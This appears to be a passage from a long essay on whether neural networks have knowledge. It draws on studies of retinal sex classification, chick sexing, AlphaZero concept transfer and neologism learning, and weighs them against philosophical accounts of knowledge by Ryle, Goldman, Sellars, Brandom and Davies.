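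If engineers connected the retinal network to a language model and the language model could not answer questions about a patient's sex, the combined system would have failed to use the distinction, but the retinal network might still make it as well as before. This failure would matter a great deal on an inferential account of concepts, which ties having a concept to using it in reasoning. But Zhang's experiment shows that such a failure can depend on a tiny fraction of the weights, so engineers would need to try further training before concluding that the language model could not learn to use what the retinal network encodes.

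## Distinctions that people could not draw before the network did

Cue tests, probes and interchange interventions all begin with a hypothesis in human terms. Such a hypothesis is easy to form for cats and dogs, because people can already tell them apart and say roughly how. But nobody could say how male and female retinas differ, even with saliency maps showing where to look. Tools that need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, still require a person to describe the features they find.

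### Using the network as a source of guesses

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, got around this problem by drawing hypotheses from pictures made with a network and testing them on eyes. They fine-tuned an object-recognition network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes and made saliency maps, which mostly highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. They also used feature visualisation, which gradually changes a photograph to raise the network's output for one class. Changing photographs towards "male" added thick, vessel-like tubes and sharpened the edge of the disc, while changing them towards "female" made the disc fade.

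The researchers concluded that vessels and discs might be more prominent in men, and derived 14 measurable hypotheses from this, such as that men have larger discs or more vessel branches. Nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant in 100 photographs not used in training. Five of these were significant again in another 400 photographs, after a correction for testing several hypotheses at once. The table gives each difference in standard deviations (d′).

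| Difference in men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Further 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More nodes, where vessel segments meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More of the upper quadrant on the temple side covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The differences shrank because only those that looked large could pass the first test, and some looked large partly by chance. The second column is therefore the better estimate, but its last two results are fragile. The reported p-values match one-sided tests. These are defensible because each hypothesis named a direction, but only the first three results would have passed two-sided tests.

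Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw a man's eye beside a woman's and picked the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time and the others 52.0 per cent, no better than guessing. Everyone spent about 15 minutes on a presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 per cent and the others 66.2 per cent, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage.

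The effect size for the ophthalmologists, d = 2.63, is very large, but it measures their gain relative to the spread of participants' scores, which were all similar. It does not mean that they became good at the task, since they still chose the wrong eye about one time in three.

Scores on a paired test like this are directly comparable to an AUC. The network's AUC was 0.73 on photographs from Vancouver and 0.66 on those from another collection. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having adopted all the knowledge they had extracted from the network.

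However, the five features do not easily explain a score of 66 per cent. Someone who could measure the largest difference in the table perfectly would get 58 per cent of pairs right. Using all five features would give about 65 per cent if they were unrelated, but the number of nodes, number of branches and total vessel length largely measure the same thing. Unless the test pairs differed more than the 400 photographs did, the participants probably used something else as well. They may have learned it from the practice pairs, or they may judge the prominence of vessels better than the software does. The study did not include a group that practised with feedback but never saw the presentation, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

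Ipek Oruç, who led the research, thinks people's scores below 100 per cent are a sign that there are more differences to discover, according to her institute, the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute. She is probably right, but people could also fall short merely because they judge the known features badly. The better evidence is that networks trained on far more photographs reached an AUC of 0.97.

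### Does the network use these features?

The study shows that the five features differ between men's and women's eyes, but not that the network uses them. The features came from pictures of the network, which is some reason to think it does. But the saliency maps relied partly on guided backpropagation, a method whose output Adebayo and colleagues found changed little when they randomised a network's weights. Both kinds of picture also highlighted the optic disc, yet none of the hypotheses about its size, brightness or edge was supported. Either the network uses something about the disc that nobody measured, or the pictures were misleading.

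Feature visualisation gives somewhat better evidence, because it changes the input to raise the network's output. But it changes the vessels, the disc and everything else at once, and the resulting images don't look like real eyes.

To establish whether the network uses a particular feature, an experimenter would have to change only that feature in real photographs. For example, one could erase a few small branches from the photographs of men and fill in the background, then see whether the output for "male" falls. As a control, one could move the same branches elsewhere without changing their number. If erasing branches lowers the output and moving them does not, the network uses the number of branches or something else that erasing them also changes, such as the total length of the vessels.

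Researchers could then use an interchange intervention to look for the internal state involved, with photographs from two men, one with many branches and one with few. If a state holds the number of branches and the network uses it, copying that state from one run to the other should shift the output for "male" even though both patients are male.

Another useful check is whether, among men alone, the network's output for "male" rises with the number of branches. This is much easier because it needs no editing. A clear correlation would not prove that the network uses branches, but the lack of one would be evidence against it.

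### What chick sexers could not say

Chick sexing was the standard example, before networks, of a discrimination that nobody could explain. Experts often say they simply see whether a chick is male or female. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Such remarks suggest that the experts respond to an overall impression that has no parts to describe.

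Horsey argues that they respond to particular cues but have no conscious access to them. His best evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel they recognise whole words at a glance. But when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", they often said yes, which suggests they had converted the letters into sounds without noticing. Birdwatchers also recognise species by a general look, which they call "jizz". Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird whose jizz nobody knew. It turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. He offers the story as a warning against trusting jizz, but it also suggests that the overall impression had depended on the tail.

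If experts use ordinary cues, we still have to explain why the skill is so hard to learn. Horsey proposes that people can learn cues unconsciously, but only from features they attend to. Nothing draws a beginner's attention to the right part of a chick, so training has to direct it there.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, had already found one of these cues. Biederman had looked at published pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without seeing how the sexes differed. The researchers then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. They noticed that a structure in these areas, about the size of a pinhead, was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch, though none of the professionals they interviewed could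 recall seeing such a diagram in training.

The researchers tested the rule on 36 students and academics, who sorted 18 pictures. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions and sorted the pictures again. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent, while those who received no instructions got slightly worse. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

This does not make the novices better sexers than the professionals. The pictures mostly showed rare and difficult types, and professionals correctly sex more than 98 per cent of live chicks, which they can press gently to change the shape of the structure. Before instruction, the correlation between novices and professionals in how often they got each picture right was 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two halves of the professional group. The novices had come to find the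 same pictures difficult as the professionals did, which is good evidence that the rule captures much of what professionals respond to.

So "cannot be put into words" seems often to mean "has not yet been put into words". Carlson could not state the rule unprompted, but he could point to the right place, and other people worked out what was there. A saliency map can help in the same way by pointing to part of a retina. Carlson could also confirm the rule when he saw it, but confirming a rule for the retinal network requires an intervention.

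Specialists can often describe a distinction once someone has grouped the cases for them. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* (Holland, Kaye and colleagues, 2024), a network learned without labels from 46,496 cross-sectional scans of the retina, and a program sorted labelled scans from the collection into 30 groups by the activations they produced in the network. Two teams of eye specialists separately looked at ten scans from each group, described what they had in common, and checked the description on ten more. The teams' descriptions matched for 27 groups, 16 of which showed signs of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, that existing grading systems do not include. But the method can only produce distinctions that specialists can see and describe. The three groups without an agreed description may have been mixtures, or they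 may have shared something that the specialists could not see.

Some distinctions are hard to explain. In *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, Hegdé and Bart (2018) trained people to sort computer-generated shapes into two categories that differed statistically in overall form. The participants then wrote down the reason for each decision, as fully as they could, for others to use. These explanations improved novices' performance only modestly. Explanations about a particular part of the shape helped much more than those about its overall form, and neither the writers nor the readers could reliably predict which ones would help.

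Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that chicks were easier to sex because a bump looks convex from almost any angle, and people quickly see the difference between convex and concave. People are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. The known differences between male and female retinas are all matters of degree. In the 400 photographs, men's eyes had 349 nodes on average and women's had 333, with a standard deviation of more than 50 in each group. A minute's instruction helped people sex chicks, but it is unlikely to help them as much with retinas, however well it is worded.

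### Teaching grandmasters a network's chess concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its activations for human chess concepts and found many. Such a search can find only concepts that people already have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold the human ones in a form that is harder to read.

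Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They searched for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated its preferred line of play from a worse one. They then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each direction, and kept the direction only if the weaker version came to choose the stronger version's moves more often in other such positions. This removed most of the candidates. To select for novelty, they kept directions that they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games.

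Four grandmasters, who had all won world titles, then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated some of these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then they tried new positions. Nobody gave them a definition of any concept. According to the study's 2023 preprint, their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44.

All four grandmasters improved, but they saw so few positions that the smallest gain amounts to a single puzzle. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from learning that the answers tended to be unusual moves. The correct answer was always AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero. Since AlphaZero plays better than any person, they probably learned better moves too, but the test did not measure that separately.

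Schut and colleagues also tested whether strengthening a concept's direction in AlphaZero's activations affected its play, but they tested concepts that people had already labelled, not the new ones that the researchers taught. Whether AlphaZero uses the new concepts is therefore about as uncertain as whether the retinal network uses vessel branches.

### New words for machine concepts

If a network draws a distinction that has no name, people can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar names encourage people to see their own concepts in a network. For example, the unit that tracked whether Amazon reviews were favourable became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would remind people that the unit's responses probably don't match what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer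 description in existing words may be able to express any new idea, but reply that people could hardly discuss houses if they had to describe one every time. They also accept that people can name a concept without understanding it.

Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. In one experiment, Google's model Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them itself. The researchers then trained a new word to stand for whatever distinguished its highest-scoring answers from its lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were extremely high in this quality, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, which the word's training had not covered, Gemma often refused to answer, and the average fell to 3.2. From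 this they learned that Gemma rates refusals as poor answers.

In later experiments, researchers asked models what their new words meant. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven qualities, such as brevity and flattery. They then replaced each word with the model's own description of it and measured whether the answers still changed. On average, the new words produced 92 per cent of the intended change and the descriptions 83 per cent. But in one case, a word for frequent use of "like" had its full effect while the model's description of it had only 32 per cent of that effect, so the model could follow this distinction much better than it could describe it.

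Gemma's synonyms for a word that meant "in a single sentence" included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened the answers of Gemini, another Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that works as a synonym for models but not for people. A researcher who judged the synonym by whether it made sense would have wrongly rejected it.

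Most of these experiments teach a model a distinction that people already have, so they mainly show that a new word can stand for one. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to stand for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. That quality has no ordinary name, which makes it a closer parallel to the retina example. Such words can also be useful even if nobody understands them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word to stand for a trait of concern, uses it as the entire system prompt during fine-tuning, and removes it before people use the model.

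### What successful teaching proves

In both the retinal and chess studies, people learned something that came from a network, but the studies support different conclusions because they scored the answers differently. Delavari and colleagues scored them against the patients' recorded sex. People who had been guessing got 66 per cent right on new pairs, which showed that photographs of men's and women's eyes differ in ways people can learn to see. This result would hold wherever the 14 hypotheses had come from, so it provides very little evidence about the network, which may use quite different features.

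The chess study scored the grandmasters' answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's moves. Their improvement therefore suggests that the examples share some regularity in how AlphaZero plays, and that people can learn it. It is weaker evidence about chess itself, because AlphaZero's preferred move may not be the best one.

Failing to teach people a distinction that a network draws would prove little about the network or the world. The difference might be real but too slight for people to see, or the teaching might be poor. A year before Biederman and Shiffrar wrote their page of instructions for sexing chicks, someone could easily have concluded that the skill couldn't be taught quickly.

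Researchers could learn more about the retinal network from teaching people if they compared mistakes as well as scores, as Biederman and Shiffrar did in their study of chick sexing. They could teach people the five features, have them judge photographs, and check whether the men they often mistook for women were also the ones the network misclassified. They would need to compare men and women separately, because otherwise any two judges who are usually right will seem to agree. Close agreement, and much closer than before the lesson, would suggest that people and the network rely on similar features. It could also arise if the lesson taught people to notice something that only correlates with what the network uses, so the experiment with erased branches would still be necessary.

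## Judging whether the discrimination counts as knowledge

Researchers could agree on the results of all these tests and still disagree about whether the retinal network knows male eyes from female ones, because philosophers have no agreed definition of knowledge. The traditional definition, justified true belief, is hard to apply to a classifier because it is unclear which of its states would be beliefs, and the classifier can't justify its answers. Four other accounts are easier to apply. They identify knowledge with skill, reliable discrimination, command of a concept, or a particular causal structure inside the system.

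### Knowledge as skill

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. A witty person can make good jokes and spot bad ones without having a recipe for either. Ryle thought people usually acquire a skill first and extract its rules later, mainly to teach beginners. A boy learning chess may start by reciting the rules, but once he can play, it doesn't matter if he forgets how to state them, as long as he keeps to them.

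Gillies (2024) applies this idea to neural networks in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*. Recognising images, transcribing speech and playing Go are skills when people do them, and deep networks do them about as well or better. We check whether a girl knows how to speak Italian by talking to her in Italian, without asking how she does it. Engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s found that skilled people often could not say what rules they followed, if any. Gillies sees no reason to demand more of a network. By this standard, the retinal network knows how to sort photographs by sex about as well as its scores indicate.

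Gillies distinguishes know-how from what he calls knowledge with a rationale, using an example from Leibniz. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day change to night within twenty-four hours, but this pattern fails in the far north. An astronomer who understands the earth's rotation can explain both why the pattern usually holds and where it breaks down. The makers of the retinal network were in the same position as the Greeks, because they could not predict from its UK Biobank scores how it would do on the diseased eyes at Moorfields.

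Research on diet illustrates how scientists build a rationale. In a study of seven countries, the physiologist Ancel Keys found a correlation of 0.84 between saturated fat intake and deaths from coronary heart disease. The Japanese ate little saturated fat and had few such deaths, but their genes might have protected them. Keys therefore studied Japanese immigrants to the United States who had adopted an American diet, and found that they had about as much heart disease as other Americans. Other researchers worked out how the fat damages arteries. An equivalent study for the retina might test whether its vessels change in people who take sex hormones. Such a study would give the researchers a rationale, but it would not change the network.

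One objection to crediting the network with know-how comes from Ryle's distinction between skill and habit. A habit produces the same performance each time, while a skilled person adapts to circumstances and keeps learning. In *Knowing How in the Age of Machines*, Lavagnoli Gonzalez asks whether deep learning yields practical knowledge or only rote skill. This is a fair question about the retinal network, because its weights no longer change and it would repeat the same mistake whenever it was given the same photograph.

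But a purely rote performer fails on new cases, and this network does well on eyes it has never processed. Requiring continued learning also seems too strong. A pianist who lost the ability to learn new pieces after a brain injury might still know how to play the old ones. Ryle's demand for adaptation is harder for the network to meet. A good clinician who receives a blurred photograph will ask for another or decline to judge, but the network will output "male" or "female" for any picture, including one of a shoe.

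Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, draws the line in a similar place. A network plausibly has a thin, performance-based know-how in the domain it was trained on. It lacks the richer tacit knowing that the philosopher Michael Polanyi described, which requires a body and an intention to mean something. Thalmann adds that a network's opacity does not make its knowledge tacit. This warning is useful because a random network is opaque too.

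Some philosophers think that all knowledge is a kind of know-how, but even this view does not clearly imply that networks have knowledge. Piccinini and Hetherington, who have animals in mind, argue in *Knowing That as Knowing How* that to know a fact is to know how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact, use it to guide action when necessary, and store traces of it. The retinal network may represent a patient's sex, but it takes no action towards the patient and keeps no trace of one photograph when it receives the next.

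### Knowledge as reliable discrimination

"Know" once commonly meant "tell apart", as when Hamlet claims to know a hawk from a handsaw. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) builds on this sense, arguing that a person knows something is true only if they can tell the actual situation from relevant alternatives in which it is false. If Sam correctly identifies Judy in the street but would have mistaken her twin Trudy for her, he does not know that it is Judy. If he can tell the twins apart, he may know that it is Judy without knowing which cues he uses. The account therefore suits a network whose makers cannot name the cues it uses.

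Goldman's best-known example is about Henry, who is driving through the country and identifies a barn. He has good eyesight and a clear view, so we would normally say he knows that it is a barn. Then we learn that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry happens to be looking at a real barn, but we no longer want to say that he knows it is one. His eyesight, his evidence and the barn are the same as before, but the fakes make it a relevant possibility that he would mistake a barn front for a barn.

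A network could be in Henry's position. Suppose again that it relies on vessel length, and that a woman with short vessels visits two clinics. Nearly all the men at the first clinic have long vessels, but many of the men at the second have a disease that shortens them. The network correctly answers "female" at both clinics, using the same calculation, but at the second it would have given the same answer for many of the men. On Goldman's account, it could know that she is a woman at the first clinic but not at the second. Knowledge in this sense depends on the population as well as the network, just as d′ does.

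The main difficulty is deciding which alternatives are relevant. If a knower had to rule out every possibility, including Descartes's demon, nobody would know anything about the world. It is less clear whether fake barns matter if the only ones are in Sweden, or if Sweden once had a single fake barn that is now gone. Goldman describes two views. On one, the meaning of "know" contains rules that determine which alternatives are relevant in any situation. On the other, it contains no such rules, and the answer depends partly on what the speaker has in mind. Goldman is attracted to the second view but leaves the matter open.

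The second view has the odd consequence that two people can agree about how a network behaves but disagree about whether it knows. For example, a few altered pixels can make a network call an elephant a car. To the staff of a clinic where nobody tampers with the photographs, such alterations seem too remote to matter, but a security engineer will take them seriously. A critic could reasonably object that their disagreement is no longer about the network.

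The best reply is to name the alternatives. For example, an evaluator can specify unaltered photographs of men over forty who attend a particular clinic, then measure how often the network classifies them as women. This makes the claim about discrimination exact, though the word "know" remains vague.

Goldman also assumes that the reliable process produces beliefs. If a classifier has no beliefs, the knowledge may belong to the clinician who reads its answer, much as the nurse, not the thermometer, knows that a patient has a fever. Thalmann similarly concludes that the network is an instrument and that the competence belongs mainly to the people and institutions that train, check and correct it. This seems right for the retinal network, because a clinician who has seen its error rates for diseased eyes can discount an answer that the network would output like any other.

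### Knowledge as command of a concept

A thermostat reliably turns on the furnace when the temperature falls to 60 degrees Fahrenheit, and a trained parrot might reliably say "That's red" in front of red things. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that such responses are not observations. Robert Brandom calls this a two-ply account of observation, in which an observer needs a reliable disposition to respond differently to different things and must also apply a concept in responding.

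For Brandom, applying a concept means making a claim that can serve as a reason and can itself need reasons. Someone who says that a ball is red is committed to saying that it is coloured and that it is not green all over, whereas the parrot takes on no commitments by saying "red". Brandom reads Sellars as holding that it makes no essential difference whether a mere responder is an artefact or a living creature. The retinal network's "female" therefore seems to have the same status as the parrot's "red".

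When the network has high confidence in "female", it always has low confidence in "male", usually because engineers use a formula that makes the two confidences add up to one. The formula would do the same if the labels were "female" and "tall", which do not exclude each other, so this pattern does not show that the network infers "not male" from "female".

Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that Anna is tall, and can also think about Ben, must be able to think that Ben is tall. If they also have the concept of being tired, they must be able to think that Anna is tired. On this view, thoughts consist of abilities that a thinker can recombine. A person who has the concept of being female can apply it to a chick, a character in a novel or a patient whose eyes they have never seen. The retinal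 network's state occurs only in response to a picture and cannot combine with other states to form a different thought.

Neither requirement demands that people know how they recognise things. An expert chick sexer who cannot describe the cue can still have observational knowledge on this account, because the sexer knows that a male chick will never lay eggs and that no chick on the belt is a hen's egg. The objection to the retinal network is that it can't do anything further with its answer, not that it can't name a cue.

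Many people will find the account too demanding. A dog that goes straight to its buried bone seems to know where the bone is, although it cannot defend a claim about it. Sellars and Brandom can reply that the dog responds reliably and usefully, and that they deny only that it is making a claim. This reply is consistent, but it makes the disagreement partly about how to use the word "know". Experiments can still test whether a system can use an answer in new reasoning.

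Language models can do this. A retinal network connected to a language model would meet much of Brandom's requirement if the combined system reported "this patient is a woman" from a photograph and then drew conclusions about which diseases to check for. Sellars thought an observer must also know that their own reports are reliable signs of what they report. Thalmann further objects that learning from more data is not the same as being answerable to other people within a shared practice. Intervening on activations won't resolve that objection, because it concerns the system's relationship to people.

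### Knowledge as a common cause

Martin Davies's account is about what happens inside the system. Budding explains it by contrasting it with explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down and the program consults it, as when it looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever the cause. The same behaviour can fit several rules, so a network that sorts cats and dogs may conform to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils at once. The philosopher W. V. Quine used this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. He asked what could make one set of rules the right one if several sets fit what people say and speakers can't state any of them.

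In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies argues that the right rule matches the causes of the behaviour. He sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. The first, semantic description, is that the inputs and outputs represent something. The second and most important, causal systematicity, is that if several transitions from input to output follow a common pattern in what they represent, a single mechanism is involved in all of them. The third, syntactic structure, is that the inputs covered by the rule share a property that causes the system to process them by that mechanism.

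A network might answer "Paris" to many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower and "Berlin" to many about the Brandenburg Gate. If one mechanism links every mention of the tower to "Paris", the network may tacitly know where the tower is. If it has memorised each sentence separately, it only conforms to the rule that links the tower to "Paris", even if it gives the same answers.

Davies thought networks with distributed representations could not meet the third condition. In such networks, many units together represent each thing, and their pattern of activity can vary with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that one mechanism handles both.

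Budding replies that the condition is too strict for language models. Their first layer, the embedding layer, turns words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send inputs through the same processing, even if they have no identical part.

Part of Davies's objection has an even simpler answer. In a typical current language model, the embedding layer gives a token the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, apart from any information about its position. So "coffee" does have the same pattern in both phrases at the input, and the patterns diverge only in later layers. Budding's weaker condition is still needed for paraphrases that share no words.

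The similarity condition is harder to apply to retinal photographs. Photographs of two women's retinas need not match in brightness at any particular point, and a woman's photograph may resemble a man's more closely than another woman's. The retinal network represents women's photographs similarly only in its later layers. If similarity there satisfies the condition, almost every successful classifier will meet it, because its last layer has to separate the classes. Whether a network knows the discrimination then depends mostly on causal systematicity.

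Another objection is that the account seems wrong to put very different systems in the same class. A network that handles new cases well through many overlapping mechanisms has no common mechanism, so the account groups it with a look-up table that also lacks one and cannot handle any new cases. One reply is to treat causal systematicity as a matter of degree, measured by how many of a rule's cases each mechanism covers. Tacit knowledge would then come in degrees too. Davies's conditions do not obviously allow this, but it suits real networks better.

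### Testing whether one component covers every case

To test for causal systematicity, an experimenter first lists the cases the rule covers. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, these include direct questions, paraphrases and questions that depend on the location indirectly, such as which river one can see from the top. The list should also include reversed questions, such as which famous tower stands in Paris. The experimenter then uses some of the cases to find a component that seems responsible for the answers, changes it, and tests the remaining cases. If one mechanism is responsible, all the answers that depend on the location should change, while answers about the tower's height or the Brandenburg Gate should stay the same. If the network memorised each sentence separately, the change would affect only one answer.

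Budding's evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who studied GPT-J and other language models in 2022. They disrupted a model's activations so that it no longer completed a sentence about the Eiffel Tower correctly, then restored the activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to the model's middle layers, which seemed to work like a memory, with the tower's name as the key and facts about it as the value.

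The researchers then changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would place the tower in Rome. The model gave the new location in response to the sentence they had edited and usually to paraphrases of it, and most answers about other things did not change. Budding describes a version of the example in which the tower moves to Berlin, and the model's description of the route there includes the Brandenburg Gate. She takes this as preliminary evidence that the layer contains a common cause of the kind Davies requires.

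The mathematics of the edit shows why the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the layer turns a key *k* into a value *Wk*, the simplest edit of this type changes the value to

*W*′*k* = *Wk* + [(*k*₀ · *k*) / (*k*₀ · *k*₀)] (*v* − *Wk*₀)

where *k*₀ is the key for the Eiffel Tower and *v* is the new value, which leads to "Rome". (Meng and colleagues used a more elaborate formula that better protects other facts.) When *k* is the tower's own key, the fraction is 1 and the layer outputs *v*. When *k* has nothing in common with that key, the fraction is 0 and nothing changes.

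The edit will therefore affect all sentences that produce the tower's key and leave most others unchanged, whether or not this layer was the source of "Paris" before the edit. Its success shows that the model treats different mentions of the tower alike at this layer and that later layers can use this layer's output. This is good evidence for the weaker version of syntactic structure but poor evidence for causal systematicity, because the edit may have created a new common cause.

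Later work by Peter Hase and colleagues supports this doubt. Budding reports that they repeated the experiments in 2023 and found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. This would be surprising if the tracing had found the only place where the model stores the fact. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, some of which duplicate others. That is plausible, but it makes it less clear that one component explains all the cases. One could call the whole set of layers a single component, but then the entire network would also count as one, and the condition would exclude nothing.

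A better test would alter the existing mechanism without writing a new fact into the weights. One could look for a part of the activation that holds only the location, and use an interchange intervention to copy it from a sentence about the Brandenburg Gate into many sentences about the Eiffel Tower. The model's answers about the tower's location should all change to "Berlin", and its answers about the tower's height should stay the same. If the location changes for some paraphrases and not others, the model probably produces "Paris" through more than one mechanism.

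### Networks with the same output and different insides

Experiments with very small networks show how much systematicity can vary among networks with the same behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. The network receives the position of a point and outputs its colour, and repeating this for every point produces the picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

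The two kinds of network produced nearly identical skulls but differed greatly inside. In the one from Picbreeder, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close one eye while the rest still looked like a skull. In the conventionally trained network, changing weights mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute what one part could, and entangled because features that could vary independently are mixed together.

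In Davies's terms, a network that draws the two halves of a face by separate means conforms to the rule that faces are symmetrical, but it has no common cause that corresponds to the rule. No test of its output would reveal this. The evidence is limited, because each network draws only one picture and never has to handle new cases. Having to do so might encourage a more unified organisation. Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that large networks are fractured.

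The retinal network could be fractured in a similar way. Because left and right eyes are mirror images, training might have produced a separate mechanism for each, with the same accuracy as a single mechanism. One could test this by using only left eyes to locate the internal state that affects the answers, then checking whether copying that state into runs on right eyes changes the answers as it should.

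### One profile, four verdicts

The four accounts are easiest to compare on a single set of results, invented here for a network that classifies sex from retinal photographs. The network's d′ is 2.2 on new patients from its home clinic and 1.6 at another hospital, with no bias towards either answer. A linear probe with high selectivity can read sex from a middle layer. When researchers copy the state the probe reads from one photograph to another, the network's answer matches the prediction in 90 per cent of swaps. The network can report only "male" or "female".

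| Account | Does the network have knowledge? | Knowledge of what? | What would change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes, in a thin sense | How to sort retinal photographs by sex | Scores near chance on new patients at home |
| Reliable discrimination | In clear cases, if its answers count as beliefs | That a particular patient is a woman, or a man | Frequent errors among the clear cases |
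| Command of a concept | No | Nothing | Use of its answers in further reasoning |
| Common cause | Probably | A rule linking some feature of the eye to an answer | Swaps that fail for a whole group of patients |

The second verdict depends on the individual photograph. At home, the network is right about 86 per cent of the time, and few people would say that someone who is wrong about one patient in seven knows each patient's sex. But some photographs provide much stronger evidence than others. Suppose that there are as many men as women and that the scores for each sex follow normal curves of equal width. Set a threshold that only the highest-scoring third of women's photographs exceed. Only about 0.4 per cent of men's photographs exceed it, so a "female" answer above the threshold is right about 99 per cent of the time.

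If the two curves have only moved closer together at the other hospital, the same cut-off gives the right answer about 96 per cent of the time. Whether that is good enough for knowledge is a matter of judgement. The calculation also treats all men at a hospital as the relevant alternatives. If the patient comes from a group in which many men score as high as women, the network is in the same position as Henry among the fake barns.

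The fourth verdict depends on how the researchers chose the swaps. If they had used all the photographs and predicted each answer from the source patient's true sex, we would expect an accuracy of at most about 86 per cent, because a state taken from a misclassified man would normally produce "female". They must therefore have used mainly photographs that the network classifies correctly. In those photographs, sex and the network's cue predict the same answer, so the swaps cannot show which one the state tracks. This is why the table describes the rule as one about a feature of the eye. States from misclassified patients would be more informative, because if a misclassified man's state changes a woman's answer to "male", the state encoded his sex and the network made its mistake later.

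An average of 90 per cent can also hide a second mechanism. The swaps might fail at random, which would fit a single mechanism with some noise. But they might instead always succeed with healthy eyes and succeed only half the time, the rate expected by chance, in the fifth of cases that involve a diseased eye. The average would still be 90 per cent, but the network would lack a common cause for all the cases the rule covers. On Davies's account, it could then at most tacitly know a narrower rule about healthy eyes.

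The probe adds little to any of the verdicts, because none of the four accounts treats encoded information as knowledge if nothing depends on it. Researchers mainly use the probe to find which state to copy. The lack of a report matters even less, because it would count against explicit knowledge, which nobody attributes to this network. The network fails on the conceptual account because it cannot reason from its answers, not because it gives no report.

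### Whether the word adds anything

One could argue that this profile leaves nothing more to find out. The d′ values predict how often the network will be right, and the swaps indicate what will happen when someone alters its states. Saying whether the network knows the discrimination adds no further prediction. On this view, the four accounts disagree only about how to use the word "know", and we should describe networks in detail instead of asking whether they have knowledge.

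Even Budding's position is compatible with much of this. She accepts that calling Davies's structures knowledge is controversial, since people who know something usually have beliefs and concepts. She keeps the term largely because Davies and others use it, and she is mainly interested in how such structures explain a model's behaviour. Her argument about language models would lose very little if we replaced "tacit knowledge" with "a common cause that matches the rule".

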